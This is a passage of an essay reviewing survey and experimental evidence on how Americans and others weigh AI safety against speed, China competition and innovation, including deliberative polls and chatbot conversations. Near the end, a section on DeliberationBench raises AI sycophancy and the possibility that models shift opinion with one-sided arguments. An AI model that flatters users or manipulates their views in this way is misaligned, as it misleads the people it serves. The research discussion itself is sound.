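A person's wish for speed or delay is therefore not by itself evidence of social distortion. A mismatch between that wish and the person's other beliefs would be more suspicious. Suppose a man puts the risk at 1%, expects AI to cure ageing, cares only about people now alive and thinks a pause would not make AI safer, yet calls for a pause. His colleague puts the risk at 50% and thinks a pause would halve it within two years, yet publicly demands faster development. Social pressure could explain either case, but so could an unstated motive, such as anger at technology companies or a financial stake in one.

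Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote, where he accepts that people may adjust what they say about the timing of AI to suit social norms. He lists this as one of several reasons their stated wishes might differ from their narrow self-interest. The others include different beliefs about the danger, love for other people, concern for future generations and misunderstanding.

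## What people choose when the trade-off is in the question

People who tell a pollster that AI should slow down may never have thought about the downsides. Pollsters can find out whether they would still want a slowdown by naming a downside in the question. American pollsters have done this many times since 2024, and the downside they name most often is that China, or an unnamed rival, gets ahead.

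### Three designs

The simplest design is a *forced choice*, in which respondents choose between, say, strict rules that might let China take the lead and looser rules that might prevent it. Their answers show which they prefer when the question mentions China, but not whether the mention changed anyone's mind, because nobody knows what the same people would have said without it.

In a *repeated question*, the pollster asks for a view, describes the trade-off and then asks again. This measures change, but respondents can usually guess why the pollster is asking twice. Some change their answer out of politeness, or because ignoring what they have just heard seems stubborn. Others repeat their first answer to look consistent.

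*Random assignment* avoids this problem. The pollster mentions China to a random half of the sample and asks each person only once. The two halves should be alike in every other way, so the gap between their answers, apart from chance differences, is the effect of mentioning China.

Different survey designs can produce quite different results from the same opinions. Suppose 66% of people would favour limits on AI if they heard nothing about China, 60% would if they heard the argument about China, and asking the question twice would lead another 5% to drop their support. A forced choice would show 60% support, a repeated question would show an 11-point fall, and random assignment would show a 6-point fall, which is the only one of these figures that measures the effect of the argument.

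### Caution against speed

When a question doesn't mention a trade-off, people can support competing goals. In AP-NORC's autumn poll, according to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it mattered little or not at all. The AP-NORC figures still imply a rough ranking, since at least three in ten people must have rated human control highly but not competing with China.

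Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by his own polling firm, Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if America might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less enthusiastic than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive.

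Gallup asked a comparable question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that aims to keep America ahead in technology. Respondents could choose to keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers a poll that Axios runs with the firm Harris, in which getting AI right the first time meant delaying breakthroughs. The December 2025 Fox News poll offered a choice between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

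Two older polls, from 2024, are useful mainly as history. The polling company Verasight paid for its own survey, and its question told respondents that AI might make "our lives better and our economies richer" but "poses safety risks and could disrupt workers’ livelihoods". *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 29% chose the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The other poll, reported in TIME's *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China, Poll Shows*, came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for caution.

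| Poll | What speed would gain or protect | Chose caution | Chose speed | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | Better lives and richer economies | 47% | 24% | Verasight |
| AIPI, June 2024, in TIME | A decisive advantage over China | 50% | 23% | AIPI |
| Harris, 2025, in Axios | Quicker breakthroughs | 77% | 23% | Axios and Harris |
| Gallup, 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Quicker AI development | 80% | 9% | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project |
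| Fox News, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | Fox News |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Staying ahead of other countries | 73% | 23% | Reuters |

The cautious option leads in every one of these polls, by at least 23 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want AI slowed only because nobody has told them about the downsides. Much of the variation in the margins comes from the answer options. Verasight, for example, offered a midpoint, which nearly three in ten people chose. Among those who took a side, 66% wanted to slow down, which is fairly close to the Reuters figure.

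Some of the questions also understate the downsides of caution. AIPI's cautious option was for America to use its lead to stop any country, including China, from building a powerful AI system. People who believed this would work could choose it without giving up much to China. In AIPI's other question, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The alternative was to move "as fast as possible", so voters who wanted AI developed quickly but with reasonable care had to choose the cautious option.

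Even the better questions are vague about what respondents would give up. They don't specify how much slower AI would develop, or what would happen to respondents if China led. Pew found that three times as many Americans think China is already ahead in AI as think the US is. Those who think China is ahead may not believe the US has a lead to lose.

Others may reject the trade-off. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep the rules and 79% thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views. The September 2026 CBS News poll found a similar combination. These views are consistent if people think that safe AI is better AI, or that China can be persuaded to slow down too. People who think so had to imagine a sacrifice they didn't expect to make when they answered the "even if" question.

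If people chose caution because it sounds respectable, they should choose it more often when speaking to an interviewer. In the Fox poll, where about three quarters of respondents spoke to a live interviewer, 80% of the sample chose caution, compared with 73% in the online Reuters/Ipsos poll. The questions differ too much for a proper comparison, but pressure from an interviewer cannot explain most of the support for caution.

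Trump's most committed supporters are the only large group in these polls without a cautious majority. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports a May poll that asked respondents to choose between putting safety first, even if China developed AI faster, and putting beating China first, even if that meant fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with MAGA split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. One possible reason China matters more to Republicans is that more of them value American leadership in AI. In Pew's June survey, 54% of Republicans called it important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

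### Raising China and asking again

In an undated survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans the same question before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Afterwards, 50% supported limits and 33% supported developing AI as quickly as possible.

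The lead for limits fell by nearly two thirds, from 47 points to 17, after respondents considered the Chinese threat, which is a large shift for a few minutes of questioning. However, no comparison group answered twice without hearing about China, and the questions in between all favoured the case against limits. One asked whether the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI was a greater danger to Americans than rapid development at home. Another asked whether people trusted the party to keep an agreement limiting AI, and 74% did not. These questions could have made it feel naive to keep supporting limits.

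In its summary, the group advises on how to use the data and says the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions", but admits that rapid development is still a minority position. While 43% agreed that Chinese leadership was the greater danger, only 33% then chose the fastest possible development. So at least a tenth of the sample feared China more than rapid AI but still didn't choose the fastest development.

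### What random assignment has found

The best-known experiment on racing with China is older than ChatGPT. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, and published it in 2019. They divided 2,000 American adults at random into four groups, as GovAI's *Appendix B* describes. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everybody read that experts saw an AI arms race beginning between the two countries. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article, in one of three versions:

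- a national security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead
- Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war
- the same warning came with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all.

Respondents then judged two statements that each included a downside. The first was that America should invest more in military AI "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

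People on average weakly agreed with both statements. Agreement with one was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the other (−0.05), although they support opposing policies. Including a downside in the wording had evidently not made people weigh it. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain the trade-off.

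That conclusion rests on one result out of six (three articles, each tested on two statements). If no article had any effect, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% test would have been about 26%, treating the six as independent. It is also odd that Musk's warning had a detectable effect and Hawking's did not, when both concerned the same war. The official's call to stay ahead of China had no detectable effect, but with about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five points.

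In a much larger experiment in December 2025, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks at work, in policing or in war. They then chose between pairs of proposals in a *conjoint* design, with three features that varied at random: whether the rules aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

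People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the difference that either of the other features made. This figure understates how often people chose safety over innovation when a pair offered both, because in some pairs both proposals had the same aim. If Lundgren and Tallberg set each proposal's aim independently, that was true of half the pairs, and the 12 points imply that people chose safety about 62% of the time in the other half. That is a clear majority, but smaller than the 73% to 80% in recent American polls. Some of the gap is due to the mix of countries surveyed. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too weak in China to rule out chance.

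In the conjoint results, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly than others, as did those who expected it to affect them personally. Whether they were on the left or right made no difference. This is what one would expect if their choices expressed their own view of the danger rather than political loyalties. Well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, so the people closest to policymaking may weigh the trade-off differently from the public.

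But respondents can't tell from a proposal that aims at "innovation" what anyone would gain from it. For *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues gave people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States a more concrete case, in which a manufacturer brings in new labour-saving technology. One group read only about the costs, and a second read about costs and benefits in general terms. A third saw figures for prices, jobs and wages before and after the change. In those figures, the product became up to 50% cheaper, and there was more work for data scientists but less for assembly workers.

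People rated the firm's decision as fairer when they read about benefits as well as costs. The average rating was 3.23 among those who read only about costs, about 0.45 higher among those who also read the general account of benefits, and 0.14 higher among those who also read the figures. Reading about benefits did not detectably change what people wanted from government. Magistro and colleagues asked about eight policies, including retraining, a basic income and a tax on firms that replace workers with machines. On a five-point scale, no policy's average rating moved by more than 0.07, well within the range of chance.

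The policies in that study would cushion the effects of automation, and only the tax might slow it down. The same is true of the experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which gave random groups a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. Without a statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A gloomy statement about jobs raised this by 6.7 points, and a cheerful one about productivity lowered it by 2.6. A balanced statement that combined the gains and the losses raised it by 4 points.

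So the losses counted for more than the gains when people heard both. Adding the gains to the pessimistic version took away less than 3 points, not much more than chance could produce, and the policies promised in the balanced statement were also different. Battiston and colleagues then tested whether respondents would act on their views. Almost 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on a public website, and about 3% did. Of the few hundred who signed, 52% chose the petition for promoting AI while protecting workers, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

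### How much each cost weighs

Competition with China is the only trade-off that has shifted answers by more than a few points, and the 14- to 16-point shift comes from the study design most likely to exaggerate the effect. The one randomised test of a message about staying ahead of China found no clear effect. The true effect of a single mention is therefore probably between zero and 16 points. To erase a lead of 66% to 19%, about 24 in every 100 people would have to change sides.

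Most people give safety more weight than growth and innovation, as the conjoint experiment and a May 2026 Fox News poll both found. In the Fox poll, 80% thought regulation should put protecting the public first, while 19% thought it should put promoting innovation first. Even so, in a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against government testing of AI convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation. But respondents were more wary of leaving AI unconstrained than of regulating it.

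Jobs are a special case because most people expect AI to destroy them, so delay looks like a way to keep them. For a slowdown to seem to have a drawback here, a pollster would have to describe quite carefully who gains work or cheaper goods from AI. Magistro's results suggest that even then, not many people would change their minds about policy.

Pollsters have hardly asked about cures, even though longer life is what can justify a large risk of extinction in Bostrom's and Jones's calculations. The "breakthroughs" in the Axios question could mean a cancer drug or a better phone. The nearest medical question comes from Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked whether people would want medical scans read by a human, AI or both, even if AI had proved more accurate. Eighty-one percent wanted both, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. Choosing both gives up little, since two readers may well be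 better than one, but the 14% rejected the more accurate reader altogether. The respondents had not been told they were ill, however, and a patient waiting for a treatment might choose differently.

### The power of whoever words the trade-off

Pollsters can change how much support a policy gets by changing the alternative, without mentioning any new downside. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred compulsory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban thus differed by 42 points, about three times the shift that the Chinese threat produced.

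Both results could come from the same preferences. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least will choose the ban over no rules, but standards over the ban. A campaigner could publish only the first result and claim that most Americans want to ban stronger AI, while an opponent could use the second to claim that only a fifth do. The gap was smaller in a question about a local data centre. When the alternative was building it under no AI-specific rules, 57% would ban it, but only 38% would when the alternative was building it with safeguards.

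Support for the case for growth can depend on which opposing argument it is paired with. Navigator Research tested one argument for building data centres, based on the economy, local jobs and competition with China, against two rebuttals. A rebuttal in favour of building, but with protections for consumers and technology companies paying their share, won by 44 points. The other, for slowing or stopping construction because of its effects on energy, health and prices, won by only 4.

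Poll sponsors know that the trade-off in a question can affect the answer. In a November 2025 poll for TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, 71% preferred a single national AI policy to 50 separate state policies. TechNet then asked how worried voters were that a "fragmented system" of state laws would make it harder to "beat adversaries like China".

AIPI, whose sympathies differ from TechNet's, found in June 2026 that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while 70% wanted states to keep some authority. Its poll included a middle option, chosen by half of respondents, that would let states act until Congress passes federal rules. Together with the 16%, about two thirds would eventually accept national rules, which is close to TechNet's 71%, so the two results are more compatible than they look. The public seems to want federal rules without a gap in regulation before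 they pass, and each sponsor stressed the part that suited it.

Results that go against a sponsor's interest deserve more trust. America's New Majority Project set out the case against China and still found that half the public supported limits. The think tank behind the Gallup poll cares about American leadership, yet it found that 80% favoured keeping safety rules. A less surprising result comes from a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers threatened by AI. It found that guardrails were more popular than being ahead of China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Sponsors on both sides have found more support for caution than for speed, so they mainly influence the size of the margin.

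Pollsters also influence which trade-off people hear about. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies strategically use talk of a race with China to present regulation as a handicap. When pollsters copy that framing, they test the industry's favourite argument but not others. Researchers could instead let respondents name the considerations themselves. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people said whether a particular use of AI should be developed, then wrote down the benefits of developing it and of not developing it. No well-known survey of this kind covers the pace of AI as a whole.

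### Small probabilities and the missing experiment

None of the forced choices above gives the chance of extinction or how much a slowdown would reduce it. We found no survey in which people weighed a stated chance of extinction from AI against cures, higher incomes or a sum of money. Economists have calculated what a perfectly rational planner would give up. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the planner would sacrifice a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk that looks almost negligible. This result follows from the model's assumptions and does not measure what the public would give up.

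People often respond weakly to the size of a danger, which psychologists call *scope insensitivity*. In an American study of the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seemed to base their answers on the thought of a dying bird, regardless of how many would be saved.

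The same thing could happen with extinction. Someone who pictures the end of humanity may choose "safety" whether the odds are one in ten or one in ten thousand, a tendency that Sunstein and Zeckhauser call *probability neglect*. Someone else may treat a one-in-a-hundred risk as zero and choose speed. The first error inflates support for a slowdown and the second deflates it, and a poll that doesn't state the odds cannot detect either. The odds matter for policy because, on Bostrom's person-affecting stance, a year's delay could not be worthwhile if the whole risk were below 0.75%, the share of people who die in a year anyway.

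People who agree about the odds can still differ in how much risk they will accept. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that Americans who called themselves more willing to take risks were more supportive of AI. Support was about 0.2 points higher for each step on an 11-point scale of willingness, or about 2 points from one end to the other. This is only a correlation, but it means that people can answer cautiously without overestimating the danger.

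An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would tell each respondent that AI carries a 1%, 10% or 30% chance of human extinction, that a five-year slowdown would remove a tenth, half or nearly all of that risk, and that the slowdown would mean a five-year wait for a cancer cure, a lower income or no downside. They would randomly assign the risk, the reduction and the downside separately, then ask each person once whether to slow down. About 4,800 people would be enough to detect a five-point difference, since roughly 1,600 would see each level of risk, each reduction and each downside.

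If people are weighing the trade-off, support should rise with the amount of risk removed and fall with the amount they must give up, whereas it should hardly change if they are expressing a general dislike of AI. The researchers would also need to ask for each person's own estimate of the risk beforehand, since someone who privately puts it at 30% will not reason as if it were 1% just because the question states that figure.

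## What arguments and deliberation change

Naming a trade-off in a survey question takes only a sentence and does little to change respondents' own estimate of the danger. Researchers have also tried to change what people think about AI with news articles, a public talk, weekends of discussion and months of debate between experts. If people's views rest on reasons, good arguments should change those views most when the arguments are new to them, and the changes should last. If their views are mainly social, the people around them should matter more than the arguments they hear.

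### From one sentence to a full article

Very short messages hardly move opinion. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) describes an experiment in which some Americans read one hopeful sentence about AI and others read that it could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither, 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence and 55% among those who read the alarming one. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

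Reading a full article changes opinion more. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, one group read a roughly 400-word mock news story about AI's benefits for health, work, safety and education. A second group read a similar story about its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the story about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points compared with the control group, while the story about benefits raised it by 0.24. The story about risks also made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI applications.

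Only the alarming story affected support for federal regulation, raising it by 0.21 points. Brodeur and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their cheerful message about the environment lowered support.

The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it may have kept more of its careless respondents. The difference of 0.91 points between the two groups of readers is more trustworthy. The risks in the story were mostly everyday ones, such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. Respondents answered straight after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

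In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim, made by critics such as Kayser-Bril, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, including biased decisions and deepfakes. In three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, they showed random groups five headlines each about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

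The headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

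So extinction headlines don't seem to make ordinary readers stop worrying about deepfakes, at least during the few minutes the experiments covered. But respondents can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, while a parliament that spends a month on one has a month less for the other. Kayser-Bril's complaint was about European politicians, and it could be right about them even if it is wrong about the public.

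### Messages that are meant to mobilise

A message can change someone's beliefs without leading them to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

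Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The existential risk messages ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, with no control group or earlier measurement to show whether any of them works. Existential risk could rank last whether every message moves people to act or none does. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single message can shift a theme's average. One unpopular line, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Respondents were also only predicting what they would do, and in the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far fewer people signed than had said they would.

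Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral, because they work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do badly. But they also had a strategy to defend, which is to win support with messages about jobs and children and then direct it towards rules, such as compulsory testing, that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

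If campaigners follow that strategy, support for regulating AI will become a less reliable sign that people fear extinction. If a mother signs a petition because a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, her signature doesn't show whether she worries about superintelligence. Polls might also understate how many people would worry about extinction if they heard the argument, because the people who believe it most would have stopped making it.

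### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a roughly 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

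*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys completed by 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended, both before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

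The median rose much further, from 50% to 70%, but mostly because of the answer options. People chose one of seven bands, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. A few people moving between those two bands can shift the median by 20 points.

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
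| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who attend an evening talk with that title are not typical, so neither average represents opinion at Harvard, let alone in the country. AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% on a similar question in a 2023 survey, though that question did not ask them to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded. The size of the change may also not carry over to other audiences. Attendees may have been unusually ready to agree with Soares, but many were already so worried that their concern had less room to grow than an ordinary audience's would.

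There was no control group, so we can't tell what caused the rise. People may have raised their answers because the arguments convinced them, because they had spent an hour thinking about the subject, or because they saw that others in the audience were worried. Some may have guessed what the speaker hoped for and answered accordingly, although they had little to gain by this because the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares calculate that the answers are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. That nearly rules out chance, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because they all predict a rise.

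Another problem is that forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have dropped out because the talk did not convince them. If none of the forty changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was about 4.4 points.

The best evidence that people were learning is that, in the table, those who knew least changed their views most. That would be expected if the arguments were new to them and familiar to the others, but newcomers may also be quicker to defer to a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares add that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident. They read this as a sign of real belief change, though agreeing with a group can also make someone more confident.

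Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study, and he and Kestin acknowledge most of the study's limits. Organisers of the next such event could easily remove the largest one. If more people apply than the hall can hold, they could admit a random selection and send every applicant the same question that night and again a month later. The Harvard surveys ended with the event, so the rise might have faded within days.

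### A weekend with strangers

A *deliberative poll* is designed to measure what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. It comes closer than any other common method to measuring *w*, the fear a person would express in private if they had the relevant information.

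In October 2023, Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford and Meta held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in four countries discussed the subject online, while a control group of 1,108 only answered the surveys (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants considered 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should use emotional cues or remember past conversations. They also said whether they thought AI has a positive impact.

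| Country | Said AI has a positive impact: before | After | Proposals on which participants moved differently from the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 7 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 8 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 11 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 4 |

Optimism rose in all four countries. These percentages compare participants with their own earlier answers, so they could include changes that affected everybody that autumn. For the proposals, Chang and colleagues also subtracted any change in the control group, and after that adjustment most opinions had moved little. In each country, about two of the 38 proposals would show a statistically significant change by chance alone. Four did in the United States, which is not much evidence of real change, but eleven did in Spain, which is good evidence. The largest American shift was 0.6 points on a 0-to-10 scale,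 against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user.

Participants became more optimistic while still recognising chatbots' faults. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by over 11 points. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose, from 60% to 71%, so some of the increase in optimism may have come from trying chatbots.

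The forum's results call for caution, partly because the people who gave up a weekend to attend may have liked technology more than those who didn't. Stanford assigned interested people at random to the forum or the control group, but only 39% of those it invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Meta, which sells AI products, also chose the countries, although an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban use the forum's data to examine whether optimism grew more in some groups than others, by age, sex, education or income. They note that earlier research also found that deliberation can make people more optimistic about AI.

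Later deliberations have continued to focus on products and present uses. In October 2025, Stanford convened 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The law covers these predictive systems but not generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Because the Colorado group had 52 people, a percentage from it would have a margin of error of up to 14 points.

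A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Microsoft, Meta and four other companies took part. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. The lab's *AI Wearables* covers two more forums with Meta, in which 550 Americans and Indians discussed wearable AI devices.

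All these deliberations concern chatbots, consumer products and decision systems, not extinction, so the growing optimism doesn't show what participants think about existential risk. A participant can leave a weekend's discussion convinced that chatbots are useful and still think that superintelligence might kill them. The forum on agents does suggest that people who deliberate may attach conditions to a risky technology instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Participants might treat the pace of AI development the same way, but nobody has shown that they would.

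A *citizens' assembly*, in which randomly chosen people meet for several days and agree on recommendations, could address superintelligence or the pace of AI directly. No well-known assembly has addressed either subject. The organisers would have to decide whether the briefing gives more space to Soares or to scientists who think he is badly mistaken, and whether it mentions cures that a slowdown might delay. They would also need a large sample. With 400 participants and a control group of 400, each person answering once at the end, they could expect to detect a shift of about ten points but could easily miss a five-point shift.

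### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Talking to an AI model is much cheaper than a weekend of discussion, and many people already do it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared the effect of these conversations with that of human deliberation. They took 65 proposals from four of Stanford's American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023. Just over half came from the Meta forum, and the rest concerned taxes, benefits, voting, and climate and energy. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, while a control group discussed travel.

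The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The control group's answers showed no such tendency, so the shift came from discussing the issue, not merely from talking to a machine.

In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while after the conversations with AI it was practically unchanged. The overall spread of opinion also narrowed in the deliberative polls. It widened slightly after the AI conversations, but not clearly more than in the control group.

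One possible reason is *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt suggest this in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, but say they are not sure. They also warn that a model might move people in the same direction as deliberation by giving faulty or one-sided arguments. A simpler explanation for the difference is that people in a private chat don't meet neighbours who disagree with them. The human results are also several years older and come from different people.

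None of the 65 proposals concerned extinction or the pace of AI, and Hewitt and colleagues did not survey the participants again later. When someone asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous, the company that made it has a stake in the answer. The six models had similar effects on opinion, which is mildly reassuring about bias from any one company, but the companies might share an interest in making AI look safe.

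### Pressure inside the group

If ten minutes with a machine moves average opinion in the same direction as a weekend of deliberation with strangers, much of that movement may come from the information and arguments that both provide, rather than from meeting other people. Differences of opinion narrowed only where people met each other. Some of that narrowing is probably the benefit Fishkin hopes for, since people who hear an opponent's reasons often find them better than expected. Some could also come from people not wanting to stand out.

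Deliberative polls collect final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, so participants have little reason to hide what they think. This removes most of the gap between *s*, what people express, and *p*, what they would say in private. The group can still change *p*, and may move people away from their informed view as well as towards it.

Discussion can push a group further towards its majority's view without anybody feeling pressure. Suppose that seven of ten people in a group worry about AI, three don't, and each contributes two different arguments for their own side. Everyone hears 14 arguments for worrying and 6 against. Even if all the arguments are equally good, the group will probably become more worried. A group with three worriers and seven sceptics would move the other way after the same briefing.

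In a 2005 experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the liberal groups were generally more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in members' anonymous answers, and opinions within each group had become more alike. Psychologists call this shift towards the extremes *group polarisation*.

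Deliberative polls try to keep groups from becoming more extreme or more uniform by mixing people at random and giving them arguments from both sides. On Stanford's online platform, software also manages the speaking queue and encourages quiet people to join in. These precautions seem to work fairly well. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular tendency towards either outcome, only a faint drift towards uniformity. Fishkin has an interest in that result, but it is based on 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue.

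Much everyday discussion of AI risk takes place in groups more like those in Colorado. Colleagues at Anthropic who speak of "crunch time" mostly hear reasons to worry, while accelerationists in San Francisco mostly hear reasons to dismiss the worry. The Harvard audience, which started at 50%, was closer to a Boulder group than to a random sample. A good deliberative poll would bring such people together with others who have never thought about the subject. This would remove the pressure of their usual circle, but they may care about the approval of the ten new people they spend the weekend with.

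Randomly assigning participants to groups allows researchers to measure how much a group influences its members. Suppose that many participants privately start with a 20% estimate of extinction, and half are randomly assigned to worried groups and half to sceptical ones. If the first half end at 27% on average and the second at 18%, the nine-point difference must come from their groups, because they all had the same briefing and started from the same estimate. To separate the effect of arguments from conformity, the organisers could show some groups only a tally of their members' estimates before any discussion. Participants who changed their estimates after seeing only the tally would be deferring to the numbers.

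### Experts who argue for months

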